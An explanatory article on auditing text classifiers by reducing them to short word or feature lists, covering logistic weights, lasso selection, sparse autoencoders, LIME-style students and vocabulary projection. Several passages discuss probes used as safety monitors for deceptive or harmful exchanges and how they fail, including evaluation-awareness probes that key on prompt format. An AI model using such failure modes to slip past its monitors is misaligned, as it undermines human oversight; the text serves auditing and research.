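# Auditing text classifiers with short lists of words and features

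## What a learned direction is and what a short list says about it

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, praise and complaint, or harmful and harmless requests. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have labeled. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. High accuracy on new texts shows that the classifier is usually right, but not which properties of a text determine its output. To find out, auditors reduce the classifier to a feature list, a short set of words or named properties, and ask people whether the list fits the concept that the labels stand for.

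### Scoring a text by adding up weights

The simplest learned classifiers count words. Suppose that a classifier of film reviews uses only three words, "superb", "dull" and "film", and that training has produced the weights 2.0, −1.5 and 0.3 for them. A review with one "superb", one "dull" and four mentions of "film" becomes the vector of counts x = (1, 1, 4). The classifier multiplies each count by its weight, adds the products, and adds a constant b called the bias, here −1.0:

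w·x + b = (2.0 × 1) + (−1.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 4) − 1.0 = 0.7

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a score z into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 becomes about 0.67, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels the review positive. Because the function equals 0.5 at z = 0, the label depends only on whether the score is above or below zero.

The three weights form a vector, w = (2.0, −1.5, 0.3), which defines a direction in the space of word counts. The further a text lies along that direction, the higher its score. With a real vocabulary, the vector has thousands of entries, but the score is computed the same way. The inputs, called features, can be any measurable properties of a text, not only word counts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a sentiment classifier with six features, including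 the number of positive words, the presence of an exclamation mark and the logarithm of the review's length.

In the three-word example, "film" has the smallest weight but decides the classification. Its contribution, the weight times the value in this text, is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Without those four mentions, the score would be −0.5 and the review would be classified as negative. In the textbook example, the exclamation mark has a weight of 2.0 but contributes nothing, since the sample review contains none. Length has a weight of only 0.7, but its value is 4.19, so it contributes 2.93 to a total score of 0.83. Without that term, this review would also be classified as negative. Every review has some length, though, so much of the 2.93 is common to all reviews and works like a second bias. Only a contribution's departure from its usual size distinguishes one review from another.

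A feature's weight also depends on its units. If text length is measured in hundreds of words instead of single words, its weight must be a hundred times larger to give the same scores. Ranking features by raw weight can therefore mislead when their ranges are very different. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual remedy, which is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training.

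### The same score inside a language model

Many current classifiers start from a language model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. To build a classifier, developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a small classification head, then train the resulting model further on labelled texts. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Google's Gemma-2-2B to separate AI-written texts from human ones. The last step of such a classifier is again w·x + b, but x now contains activations instead of word counts. Their head has two outputs, one for each class, but only the difference between them affects the verdict, so subtracting one set of weights from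 the other gives a single direction.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on the activations of a model that stays unchanged. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and researchers first used them to find out what information each layer held. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a more recent use of probes as safety monitors, which often detect deceptive or high-stakes exchanges earlier and with less computation than classifiers that process the text itself.

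The same formula covers a word-count classifier, the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and a probe, but the coordinates of x mean different things. In a word-count classifier, each coordinate is the count of a known word, so its weight can be interpreted directly. The coordinates of activations have no such known meanings. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why for the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Each layer reads and writes through a matrix, so one can rotate the whole space, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get a model that computes the same function with entirely different coordinates. They tried this on a model whose normalisation step they had first changed so that rotation would not affect it, and the model's performance hardly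 changed. The weight on any one coordinate, say number 812, would be different after every rotation, so it cannot be interpreted by itself.

Trained models do not quite behave as this argument predicts. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. They provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which updates the model's parameters during training and treats each coordinate separately. The extreme values do not make these coordinates interpretable.

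Looking at single neurons does not solve the problem either, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This happens even though neurons apply a nonlinear function one coordinate at a time and so can't be freely rotated, which might give some hope that each stands for something. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An auditor who saw a large weight on that neuron would not know which of the four mattered.

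### Rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder

One possible cause of such mixtures is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, and gives each feature its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these combinations. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

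Here c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on the given token. The encoder computes the activities. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it multiplies the centred activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then scales each direction by its activity and adds up the results. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises activity, so the solution is sparse, meaning that only a few of the fᵢ are nonzero.

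The dictionaries are much larger than the vectors they describe. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) analysed a news-topic classifier whose activations have 768 coordinates. Their SAE has 6,144 features, of which exactly eight can be active on any one token. The SAEs for the language model GPT-2 in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a vector of the same length.

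These features come without names, so a person or, increasingly, another language model has to read the passages that activate each feature and work out what they have in common. In the news classifier, Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature that responds to sports statistics. They also warn of poor features, which respond to several unrelated concepts or follow no visible pattern.

An auditor can use a dictionary to translate a classifier's direction into named features. Substituting the right-hand side of the formula for x in w·x + b gives feature i a weight, the dot product w·dᵢ. The feature's contribution on a given token is fᵢ(x) times that weight. The weight is large when the feature's direction is close to w and zero when the two are at right angles, however often the feature is active. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) applies this method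 to a linear classifier of face photographs, and the algebra is the same for text.

### Three kinds of list

The list an auditor can make depends on the classifier. For a word-count classifier, the natural choice is the words with the largest positive and negative weights. Such a list can also approximately describe a neural network. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had a language-model classifier label thousands of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, trained a linear word classifier to reproduce those labels, and showed people the linear classifier's top 20 words for each class. The two classifiers agreed on 88.2 per cent of the reviews, so the words describe the original only to that extent.

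A direction inside a language model can also yield a list of tokens. The model's output matrix has one direction for each token in its vocabulary, and an auditor can look up the tokens whose directions best match w. The resulting list is sometimes meaningless. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this on probes for what is important in a model's reasoning and found no meaningful set of tokens for any model, dataset or layer. One layer's top tokens included "accommodating", "_logic" and "imaginative", along with fragments such as "mou" and "akter".

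In a list of named SAE features, each entry is a phrase. For a detector of AI-written peer reviews, Dugan and colleagues list the word "thorough" as a feature that pushes towards a machine author, and "I" at the start of a sentence as one that pushes towards a human. They trained a new linear classifier on the SAE features, with an L1 penalty that drives most weights to zero, rather than translating the original detector's direction. The list therefore describes the new classifier, and it describes the original only as far as the two behave alike.

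All these lists describe a classifier as a whole, while a more familiar kind of explanation highlights words in one text. With a linear classifier, the highlights show how much each word contributes to that text's score, and the list shows the weights used to calculate those contributions. A heavily weighted word is not highlighted if it is absent from the text, so a reviewer may need to see many texts before noticing it.

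For other classifiers, the highlights are an approximation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The few words it keeps explain the classifier's behaviour around that one text, and may differ from the features that matter elsewhere or across the whole collection. These highlights are useful to a reviewer deciding whether one student's essay was wrongly flagged. Deciding whether to use the detector at all requires judging the classifier as a whole, and for this Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing a selection of explained texts chosen to cover its main features.

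### What an audit asks and where it can fail

Auditors check whether the classifier learned the intended concept or something correlated with it in the training data. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages, but the explanation for one of its predictions was based on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The word is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the concept. Deleting the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of prolific posters.

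Researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but others showed that these probes failed on simple changes such as negation. Marks and Tegmark, quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, suggested that the probes had found "other features that correlate with truth on their training data". *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes meant to detect harmful requests on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these questions. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites accuracies above 98 per cent for probes of this sort on texts like those in their training data, so the usual accuracy test would not have exposed the fault.

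Sometimes a probe learns the wrong feature solely because of its training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Standard probes classed more than 94 per cent of real-use prompts in benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on data in which format and context varied independently learned to distinguish the contexts. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but a probe could fit the original training data by using format instead.

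*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a probe's accuracy does not show which features make it fire. A feature list is meant to identify them, but it can fail in three places.

A short list may not match the direction it describes, because it leaves out small weights. A list made with an SAE also loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Dugan and colleagues adapted SAEs to general text, the SAEs left between 11 and 15 per cent of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained, depending on the layer; for the fine-tuned detector, the figure was 3 to 5 per cent. The effect of this loss depends on how much of the classifier's direction, w, lies in the missing part, so a small loss can matter more than a large one. Auditors therefore measure fidelity, which is how closely the listed features alone reproduce the classifier's score or verdict.

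A feature's name may not match what the feature measures. A word-count feature called "film" simply counts the word "film", but SAE features are named from examples, which can fail to reveal a condition for the feature to activate. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in any other context in the data, the description will probably mention only "Tom" and still get a perfect score when checked against the same data. In an informal test of their own descriptions, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

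A reader may not infer the right concept from the list, even when the weights are exact and the names correct. Arora and colleagues let people practise on a linear classifier of genuine and fake hotel reviews, with its true weights shown as highlights. The participants then guessed its labels correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, against 53.1 per cent for people who had seen no weights, a difference that chance could easily explain. They had still learned something, because when asked to lower the classifier's confidence by rewriting new reviews without highlights, they lowered it by 8.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others.

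## Making a word list from a classifier that counts words

A simple way to make a list from a classifier that counts words can be to sort the vocabulary by weight and print the top words. *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for ELI5, a Python library that displays classifiers' weights, does this for a classifier that assigns messages to four internet newsgroups, on atheism, Christianity, medicine and computer graphics. The classifier has a separate set of weights for each newsgroup, so there are four lists.

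The graphics list begins sensibly, with "graphics", "images", "files" and "software". But on the atheism list, "mathew" and "keith" rank above "atheism", and the word with the most weight for Christianity is "rutgers", the name of an American university. Like the newsgroup classifier in the previous section, this one had picked up people's names and fragments of their e-mail addresses. When the tutorial's author removed headers and footers from the training and test messages and trained the classifier again, accuracy on 1,502 test messages fell from 89.1 to 85.2 per cent. The first figure was too high because the old test messages had the same kinds of headers as the training messages, so the new classifier is probably no worse on messages from strangers.

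These lists are only excerpts. The atheism list shows nine of the nearly 35,800 words that have a nonzero weight in the atheism direction, and the many small weights together can outweigh the few large ones. Getting a short list of every word the classifier uses requires training it so that most weights are exactly zero.

### From labelled texts to a short list

Jia, Miratrix and colleagues (2014) developed a procedure for making such lists from news articles in *Concise Comparative Summaries (CCS) of Large Text Corpora with a Human Experiment*. To summarise how the *New York Times* covered a country, they trained a classifier to separate articles about that country from all the others, and used the few words with nonzero weights as the summary. An auditor can follow the same steps.

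The first step is to label the texts, which Jia and colleagues did by keyword. They labeled an article as being about China if "China", "Chinas" or "Chinese" appeared in it at least once, or at least two or three times under stricter rules. Under some of the rules, they also discarded articles that mentioned the country but too few times to qualify, since their subject was uncertain.

The negative examples affect the list as much as the positive ones. When Jia and colleagues compared headlines about energy in the *New York Times* with those in the *Wall Street Journal*, the phrases typical of the *Times* included "music review", because 17 reviews had used words such as "energy" or "solar" in their headlines. Comparing the *Times*'s energy headlines with its other headlines gave "renewable", "greenhouse", "shale" and "pipeline". A word list describes a contrast between two sets of texts,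 so a reviewer needs to know what both sets were.

Next, a program counts every word and short phrase in every text. If a keyword search labelled the texts, the program then drops the search terms, since a list for China that consisted of "China" and "Chinese" would only repeat them. If people labelled the texts, there are no search terms to drop, and an auditor would want to know if the classifier relied on a single obvious word.

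The fourth step is to rescale the counts. Words such as "and" or "the" vary a lot from text to text simply because they are so frequent, and some of that variation will line up with the labels by chance. One remedy is to delete a fixed list of such stop words. This works poorly for phrases, and a general list will not include words that are uninformative only in a particular collection, as "country" is in international news. The alternative is to shrink the counts of common words. With cᵢⱼ as the count of word j in text i, L2 rescaling divides each count by the overall size of that word's counts:

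xᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(c₁ⱼ² + c₂ⱼ² + … + cₙⱼ²)

The other common method, tf-idf, divides the count by the text's total count qᵢ and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on dⱼ, the number of texts containing the word, out of n texts in all:

xᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ / qᵢ) × log(n / dⱼ)

A word that occurs in every text gets a factor of log 1, which is zero, and so disappears.

The last two steps are to select the words and to cut the list to length. Jia and colleagues usually aimed for 15 entries and dropped any entry contained in a longer one, such as "united" when "united states" was also on the list.

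### Why an L1 penalty produces zeros

The selection method that Jia and colleagues favoured is the lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty. With yᵢ as the label of text i, either +1 or −1, the lasso looks for the weights w and the constant b that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part measures how far the scores are from the labels. The second part is the penalty, and λ sets its price per unit of weight. L1-penalised logistic regression keeps the penalty but measures the misfit differently:

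Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here a text adds little to the sum if its score is far on the correct side of zero.

The case of a single word shows why the lasso sets some weights to zero. If L2 rescaling has made the word's squared values sum to 1 and we leave out b, multiplying out the squares reduces the lasso's sum to (w − a)² + λ|w| plus a constant, where a = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ measures how closely the word follows the labels. Without a penalty, the best weight is a. The penalty moves it λ/2 closer to zero, or to exactly zero if a is within λ/2 of zero. At λ = 1, a word with a = 2 gets a weight of 1.5, and a word with a = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.

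A penalty on the squared weight, λw², would not do this. Raising the second word's weight from 0 to 0.1 improves the fit by 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07. The L1 penalty rises by 0.1 for that step, which is more than the gain, but the squared penalty rises by only 0.01. The word therefore stays in the classifier with a small weight under the squared penalty, as nearly all words do in the newsgroup example.

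The penalty also makes rescaling more important. Miratrix and Ackerman (2016) point out in *Conducting sparse feature selection on arbitrarily long phrases in text corpora* that a word with large, variable counts needs only a small weight to change the score. It therefore incurs a smaller penalty than a rare word with the same effect and is more likely to get onto the list by chance.

### Setting the penalty by length

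A higher λ gives a shorter list. The usual way to set λ is cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts labels on texts held out of training. Jia and colleagues instead searched for the value that gave the number of words they wanted. They accepted that the resulting classifier would usually be too simple to predict well, because they needed a list people could read.

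Miratrix and Ackerman measured the difference on 49,558 reports of workplace deaths and serious accidents from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They made a list for each of 100 keywords that the agency uses to tag its reports. When cross-validation set the penalty, the lasso's lists had 194 words on average. With phrases of up to three words allowed, the lists had 440 entries, and half the entries on a typical list occurred 13 times or fewer in the whole collection. Miratrix and Ackerman's own method used a stricter penalty and gave 25 entries on average, but its predictions were worse. They compared predictions using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged reports that deserved the tag with the share of tagged reports that the classifier found. Their method averaged 0.23, against 0.28 for the lasso with single words and 0.36 with phrases.

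They set their stricter penalty by shuffling the labels among the reports at random and finding the λ at which the list became empty. They did this ten times and used the highest λ. If any phrase stays on the list at that penalty with the real labels, the labels are probably related to the text. But the test applies to the list as a whole, and some phrases may still be on it by chance.

A minimum penalty can keep rare phrases off the list. In one list for the keyword "disease", a low penalty let in "lion" because one report about a plague-ridden mountain lion used the word eight times. Suppose that few texts are positive, so that the classifier gives every text a score near −1, and that a phrase occurs once in each of r positive texts and nowhere else. After L2 rescaling, its value is 1/√r in each of those texts. As the phrase's weight rises from zero, the squared error starts to fall at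 a rate of 4/√r for each text, or 4√r for all r texts together. Any penalty λ of at least 4√r keeps the phrase off the list. λ must be at least 4 to exclude phrases found in a single text, and at least 8 to exclude phrases found in four.

The drawback of setting the penalty by list length in an audit is that a higher penalty changes the classifier as well as what the reviewer sees of it. A 15-word list made this way completely describes a classifier that uses 15 words, but the classifier in service may use thousands. If it does, the 15-word classifier is a stand-in, and the auditor still has to measure how closely it matches the one in service.

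### Frequency, correlation and the lasso compared

Two simpler methods score each word separately and keep the highest-scoring words. Co-occurrence ranks words by their average rescaled count in the positive texts. Correlation ranks them by how strongly they correlate with the label, which depends on the difference between a word's averages in the positive and negative texts. Jia and colleagues applied these and the two L1 methods to the *Times*'s coverage of China in 2009. They used whole articles and L2 rescaling, and counted an article as positive if it mentioned China at least twice.

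| Selection method | List for "China" |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | and, by, contributed research, for, global, has, hu jintao, in beijing, its, of, that, the, to, xinhua, year |
| Correlation | beijing and, beijings, contributed research, from beijing, global, in beijing, li, minister wen jiabao, president hu jintao, prime minister wen, shanghai, the beijing, tibet, xinhua the, zhang |
| L1-penalised logistic regression | asian, beijing, contributed research, euna lee, global, hong kong, jintao, north korea, shanghai, staterun, uighurs, wen jiabao, xinhua |
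| Lasso | asian, beijing, contributed research, exports, global, hong kong, jintao, north korea, shanghai, tibet, uighurs, wen jiabao, xinhua |

Nine of the 15 entries on the co-occurrence list are function words such as "of" and "the", even after rescaling. The correlation list omits these because they are about as common in other articles, but five of its entries are variants of "Beijing" and three are the names and titles of two politicians. Each variant correlates with the label, but scoring words separately does not account for how little a second variant adds to the first.

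The lasso can leave out redundant phrases because it fits all the weights together. Jia and colleagues describe it as a repeated search that finds the word most correlated with the labels, subtracts its influence from them, and then looks for the word most correlated with what remains. Once "beijing" is in the classifier, adding "in beijing" explains little more. This leaves room on the list for "uighurs", "exports" and "north korea", though a word can also be missing because a correlated one took its place. The lasso and L1-penalised logistic regression agree on 11 of their 13 entries. In Jia and colleagues' implementation, the lasso took about 9 seconds to select the phrases for a list and L1-penalised logistic regression took about 105, while the simpler methods took one second.

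One entry, "contributed research", appears on all four lists. It probably comes from the credit lines in which newspapers thank local staff. The phrase distinguishes the articles about China but has nothing to do with China itself, so an auditor would treat it as a spurious feature. None of the four methods could have removed it, since they select words only by how well they predict the label.

### Which lists readers preferred

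Jia and colleagues then asked people to rate lists like these. They combined four choices: the unit of text (whole articles or single paragraphs), five labelling rules, three ways of handling common words (a stop-word list, L2 rescaling and tf-idf), and the four selection methods. They left out the rules that required three mentions in a single paragraph, and applied the remaining 96 combinations to the *Times*'s international coverage of 15 countries in 2009.

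The 36 respondents, all undergraduates, each answered six blocks of questions. Each block covered one randomly chosen country. Respondents first read the opening 120 words of four articles and rated how relevant each was to the country. They then rated four lists for the same country, drawn at random from the 96. The main measure of quality was the mean of their ratings for content, relevance and redundancy.

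This design gives 864 list ratings, or about nine for each of the 96 methods, which is too few to rank the methods individually. Jia and colleagues instead used regression to estimate the effect of each choice across all the lists that shared it. The regression allowed for differences between respondents and between countries, both of which were large.

With whole articles, the lasso and L1-penalised logistic regression scored significantly higher than co-occurrence and correlation. With paragraphs, only co-occurrence was significantly worse than the rest. Among the ways of handling common words, tf-idf scored highest for articles, followed by L2 rescaling and then the stop-word list. For paragraphs, L2 rescaling scored highest, and tf-idf did no better than the stop-word list. The labelling rule made no detectable difference with articles.

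The reversal between articles and paragraphs follows from the tf-idf formula. Suppose that "with" occurs in 95 per cent of articles but only 30 per cent of paragraphs, and that an informative word occurs in 1 per cent of either. In articles, the informative word's factor is about 90 times that of "with", which practically keeps "with" off the list. In paragraphs it is less than four times as large, so "with" can still make the list. L2 rescaling depends mainly on a word's total count in the collection, which doesn't change with how the texts are divided. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend L2 rescaling for short texts, and expect the same to hold for headlines, comments and tweets.

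Rescaling also changed how much the selection method mattered. With tf-idf on whole articles, the four selection methods did not differ significantly, and even ranking by frequency gave acceptable lists. With the lasso, the three ways of handling common words did not differ significantly for either unit of text. These comparisons use only part of the data and could have missed moderate differences. Although another method scored slightly higher in some combinations, Jia and colleagues recommend the lasso, mainly for its consistency, because people seldom know in advance which rescaling suits a collection.

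An earlier experiment on the same newspaper suggests that a method can predict well and still produce word lists that readers don't find apt. Gawalt (2012), in *Convex Approaches to Text Summarization*, showed five undergraduates three paragraphs about a country and four word lists, two for that country and two for a different one. Each student did 60 trials, picking the list that best captured the paragraphs. Students chose lists from L1-penalised logistic regression in 65 per cent of the trials in which they appeared, and lists from co-occurrence, with stop words removed, in 51 per cent, though the evidence for a difference between the two was weak. A third method, which ranked each word by a separate significance test, predicted the labels about as well as the L1 method, but students chose its lists only 14 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

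The method that readers chose least, at 10 per cent, produced lists made up mostly of words with negative weights. Gawalt suspects that readers get little from being told what a topic is not about. Negative weights are also hard to interpret, because a word can get one just to offset a related word with a positive weight. Miratrix and Ackerman let the user forbid negative weights, which simplifies the list but leaves out words that count against the label.

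Both experiments measured how well a list seemed to fit a small sample of texts. Readers did not have to predict what a classifier would do with a new text or judge whether it had learned the right concept. An entry that makes a list fit its topic less well can also make the list more useful in an audit. "Contributed research" would presumably lower the rating of a list about China, but it is the entry that would alert an auditor to a fault.

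### Phrases of any length

Single words can be too vague for a reviewer, but counting all longer phrases soon takes a lot of computation. The accident reports contained 8,698 distinct words that occurred at least five times, but 363,132 distinct phrases of up to five words. Miratrix and Ackerman's program, which builds on earlier work by Ifrim and colleagues, avoids counting them all in advance. It repeatedly searches for the phrase for which a change in weight would reduce the penalised error fastest, then adjusts that weight. The search starts from single words and extends each phrase one word at a time.

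The search is manageable because a longer phrase cannot occur more often than the phrase it begins with. For example, "propane powered forklift" cannot occur more often than "propane powered". The program uses the counts of the shorter phrase to calculate an upper limit on the score of any extension. If that limit is below the best score found so far, it skips all the extensions. Phrases can also contain gaps that match any word. Rescaling makes the limits looser, so the program skips fewer phrases, and on long legal decisions it took about nine minutes per list.

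The collection held 17 reports tagged for the solvent methylene chloride. The first list consisted of "methylene" and "chloride". After Miratrix and Ackerman banned both words, the program returned eight phrases, among them "a bathtub", "paint stripper" and "and reglazing". These fit a real pattern, as at least 14 workers had died since 2000 in circumstances related to refinishing bathtubs with the solvent. The list was still incomplete, because six of the 17 reports contained none of the eight phrases. Four of those six concerned strippers for tiles, floors and furniture. A stricter penalty, set by shuffling the labels, left only "a bathtub" and "stripper contained".

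The list for carbon monoxide needed several rounds of banning, which removed "poisoning", "exposure", "ppm" and "hyperbaric", a term from the treatment. No standard stop-word list would contain these words, and they predict the tag, so only a person can decide that they are uninformative. That decision depends on the list's purpose. Safety researchers looking for unknown hazards can ban the obvious words, but an auditor who did so would hide the words the classifier relies on most.

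The strength of the rescaling determines how specific the entries are. Miratrix and Ackerman replaced the squares and square root in L2 rescaling with an adjustable power q. At q = 1.2, which penalises common phrases heavily, the lists averaged 8 entries of about three words each, such as "were using a gasoline". At q = 4, the lists averaged 35 shorter entries, and the one for carbon monoxide included "employees" and "were". These general words are harder to interpret but not necessarily accidental, since "employees" occurs in 52 per cent of the carbon monoxide reports, against a baseline of 11 per cent. Miratrix and Ackerman recommend looking at lists for several values of q.

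### Imitating a classifier that does not count words

The same procedure can list words for a classifier that does not assign weights to individual words. A word-count classifier, often called the student, is trained to predict the decisions of the original classifier, called the teacher. The texts need no human labels because the teacher's decisions, right or wrong, serve as the labels. Arora and colleagues did this in the hotel-review study described earlier.

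Only 1,600 hotel reviews came with such labels, so Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more from TripAdvisor and labelled them with the teacher, a version of the language model BERT. Words from the student model helped people manipulate BERT's predictions.

The student's 88.2 per cent agreement with BERT should be compared with the agreement one would expect without any imitation. On the original test reviews, BERT was right 89.8 per cent of the time, and a word-count classifier trained directly on the human labels was right 87.8 per cent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, these two classifiers would agree on about 80 per cent of reviews because both are usually right. The student's agreement is only about 8 percentage points higher. The balance of the labels also matters. If a teacher labels 85 per cent of the texts "genuine", a student that gives every text that label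 will agree with it 85 per cent of the time without having learned to tell the texts apart.

A student can also be trained on altered copies of a single text, which is how LIME produces its highlights. *TextExplainer*, a tutorial on the ELI5 library's version of LIME, shows how agreement scores can reveal or fail to reveal a poor student. The program made 5,000 altered copies of a message about kidney stones. The student matched an opaque newsgroup classifier's labels on 98.6 per cent of held-out copies, with copies closer to the original given more weight.

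The tutorial then describes an artificial classifier that labelled a text as medical if it contained "medication" or had an odd number of characters. The student found "medication" but had no feature for length, and agreement dropped to 79 per cent. Adding a feature for odd or even length raised agreement to 100 per cent. A student can only list the kinds of features it is given, so low agreement may mean that the important feature is not a word.

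A high score is harder to interpret. In another test, the opaque classifier used sequences of four or five characters instead of words. A word-based student still agreed with it on 92 per cent of the copies, and the words it highlighted looked plausible. When the program changed at most three characters per copy, a character-based student agreed with the classifier on 99.9 per cent of labels but matched its probabilities badly. Most of these copies were so close to the original that they kept its label, so a student could agree on nearly all of them without learning which characters mattered.

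## Turning a direction inside a language model into tokens

A word-count student can only imitate a language-model classifier, but an auditor with access to the model can translate the classifier's direction w into tokens. The simplest way is to compare w with the vectors the model uses to choose its output. Auditors can also find the tokens in a large text collection that the classifier scores highest, approximate w as a sum of a few token vectors, or break the score down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. These methods differ greatly in the resources they need, and they can give very different lists for the same direction.

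### Vocabulary projection

A language model predicts the next token by comparing its last activation vector, x, with a stored vector uᵥ for every token v in its vocabulary. The result, uᵥ·x, is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Vocabulary projection replaces the activation with the classifier's direction:

sᵥ = uᵥ·w

The auditor sorts the tokens by sᵥ and reads both ends of the list. Ignoring a normalisation step just before the output, adding w to the last activation would raise the logits of the top tokens the most and lower those of the bottom tokens the most. Models also store an input vector for each token, but these seem to work less well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) got better descriptions of features inside models from the output vectors than from the input vectors.

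The procedure needs no texts and very little compute. Mistral's Ministral-3-8B model has 131,072 output vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so one projection takes about 540 million multiplications. The model does the same calculation every time it predicts a token.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) projected emotion directions from layer 31 of a Gemma model, with uneven results. The "angry" direction gave "anger", "rage" and "angrily", and the "proud" direction gave "proudly" and "beaming". But the top five tokens for "inspired" were "neglected", "excited", "inspired", "dusty" and "ideas", and few readers would guess the emotion from that list. The bottom of the lists was mostly noise. For example, the tokens that the "loving" direction suppressed most included "politely" and the German word for "settings".

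Projection works better in late layers because fewer layers remain to change the direction's effect on the output. Adding a small amount of w in an early layer changes the last activation by roughly Jw, where the matrix J summarises what the later layers do to a small change. The tokens that w promotes are those with a high uᵥ·(Jw). Vocabulary projection leaves J out, which assumes that the later layers pass w on unchanged. This assumption is partly true, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives this assumption of a shared vector space as the method's main limitation.

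Projecting activations instead of directions makes the effect easy to see. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ministral on a sentence that begins "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". At the last word, the top tokens in the first dozen layers included "Arias", "Nobody" and "Alles". The top token was "city" from layer 19 and "Paris" from layer 25 (the layers are numbered 0 to 34). A token list for a classifier's direction from layer 8 would probably be just as meaningless, however accurate the classifier.

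Researchers can fit a lens, which means estimating J from a collection of texts and including it in the calculation. The choice of texts then affects the tokens. He and colleagues fitted one lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, and applied both to the same activations from 80 prompts. On Ministral, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100 per cent of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top tokens for only 1 to 10 per cent. An auditor who uses a fitted lens on a classifier's direction should therefore try more than one set of texts.

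Some directions can't be read clearly as tokens in any layer, such as those of the probes for important reasoning steps in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. One likely reason is that a probe can detect information that the model hardly uses to choose its next tokens. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly small changes to activations affect the output of four language models. In any one context, the output was sensitive mainly to changes along the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1 per cent of the available dimensions. Moving activations along a probe's direction affected the output only 37.6 per cent more than moving them along a random one.

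*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found a similar separation for a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B. Removing the internal features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next token's score lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 on average and changed none of the predicted tokens. A meaningless projection list therefore doesn't show that the probe has learned nothing.

### Scoring every token in a corpus

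Vocabulary projection concerns the tokens that a direction would promote in the output. To find the input tokens that go with a high score, an auditor can run the model over a large collection of ordinary text and compute the classifier's score at every position. If xₜ is the activation at position t and token v occurs nᵥ times, the token's average score, leaving out the constant b, is

s̄ᵥ = (1/nᵥ) Σₜ w·xₜ

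with the sum taken over the positions where v occurs. The auditor lists the tokens with the highest averages, or the highest-scoring positions together with the words around them.

The tokens on which a direction scores highest can differ completely from the tokens found by projecting it onto the vocabulary. A direction that detects harmful requests might score highest on "explosives" in the request but promote "cannot" in the answer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence in one of its comparison methods for describing single neurons. A language model receives the 20 examples that activate a neuron most strongly and the tokens from projecting the neuron's weights, then writes a description of at most 50 words.

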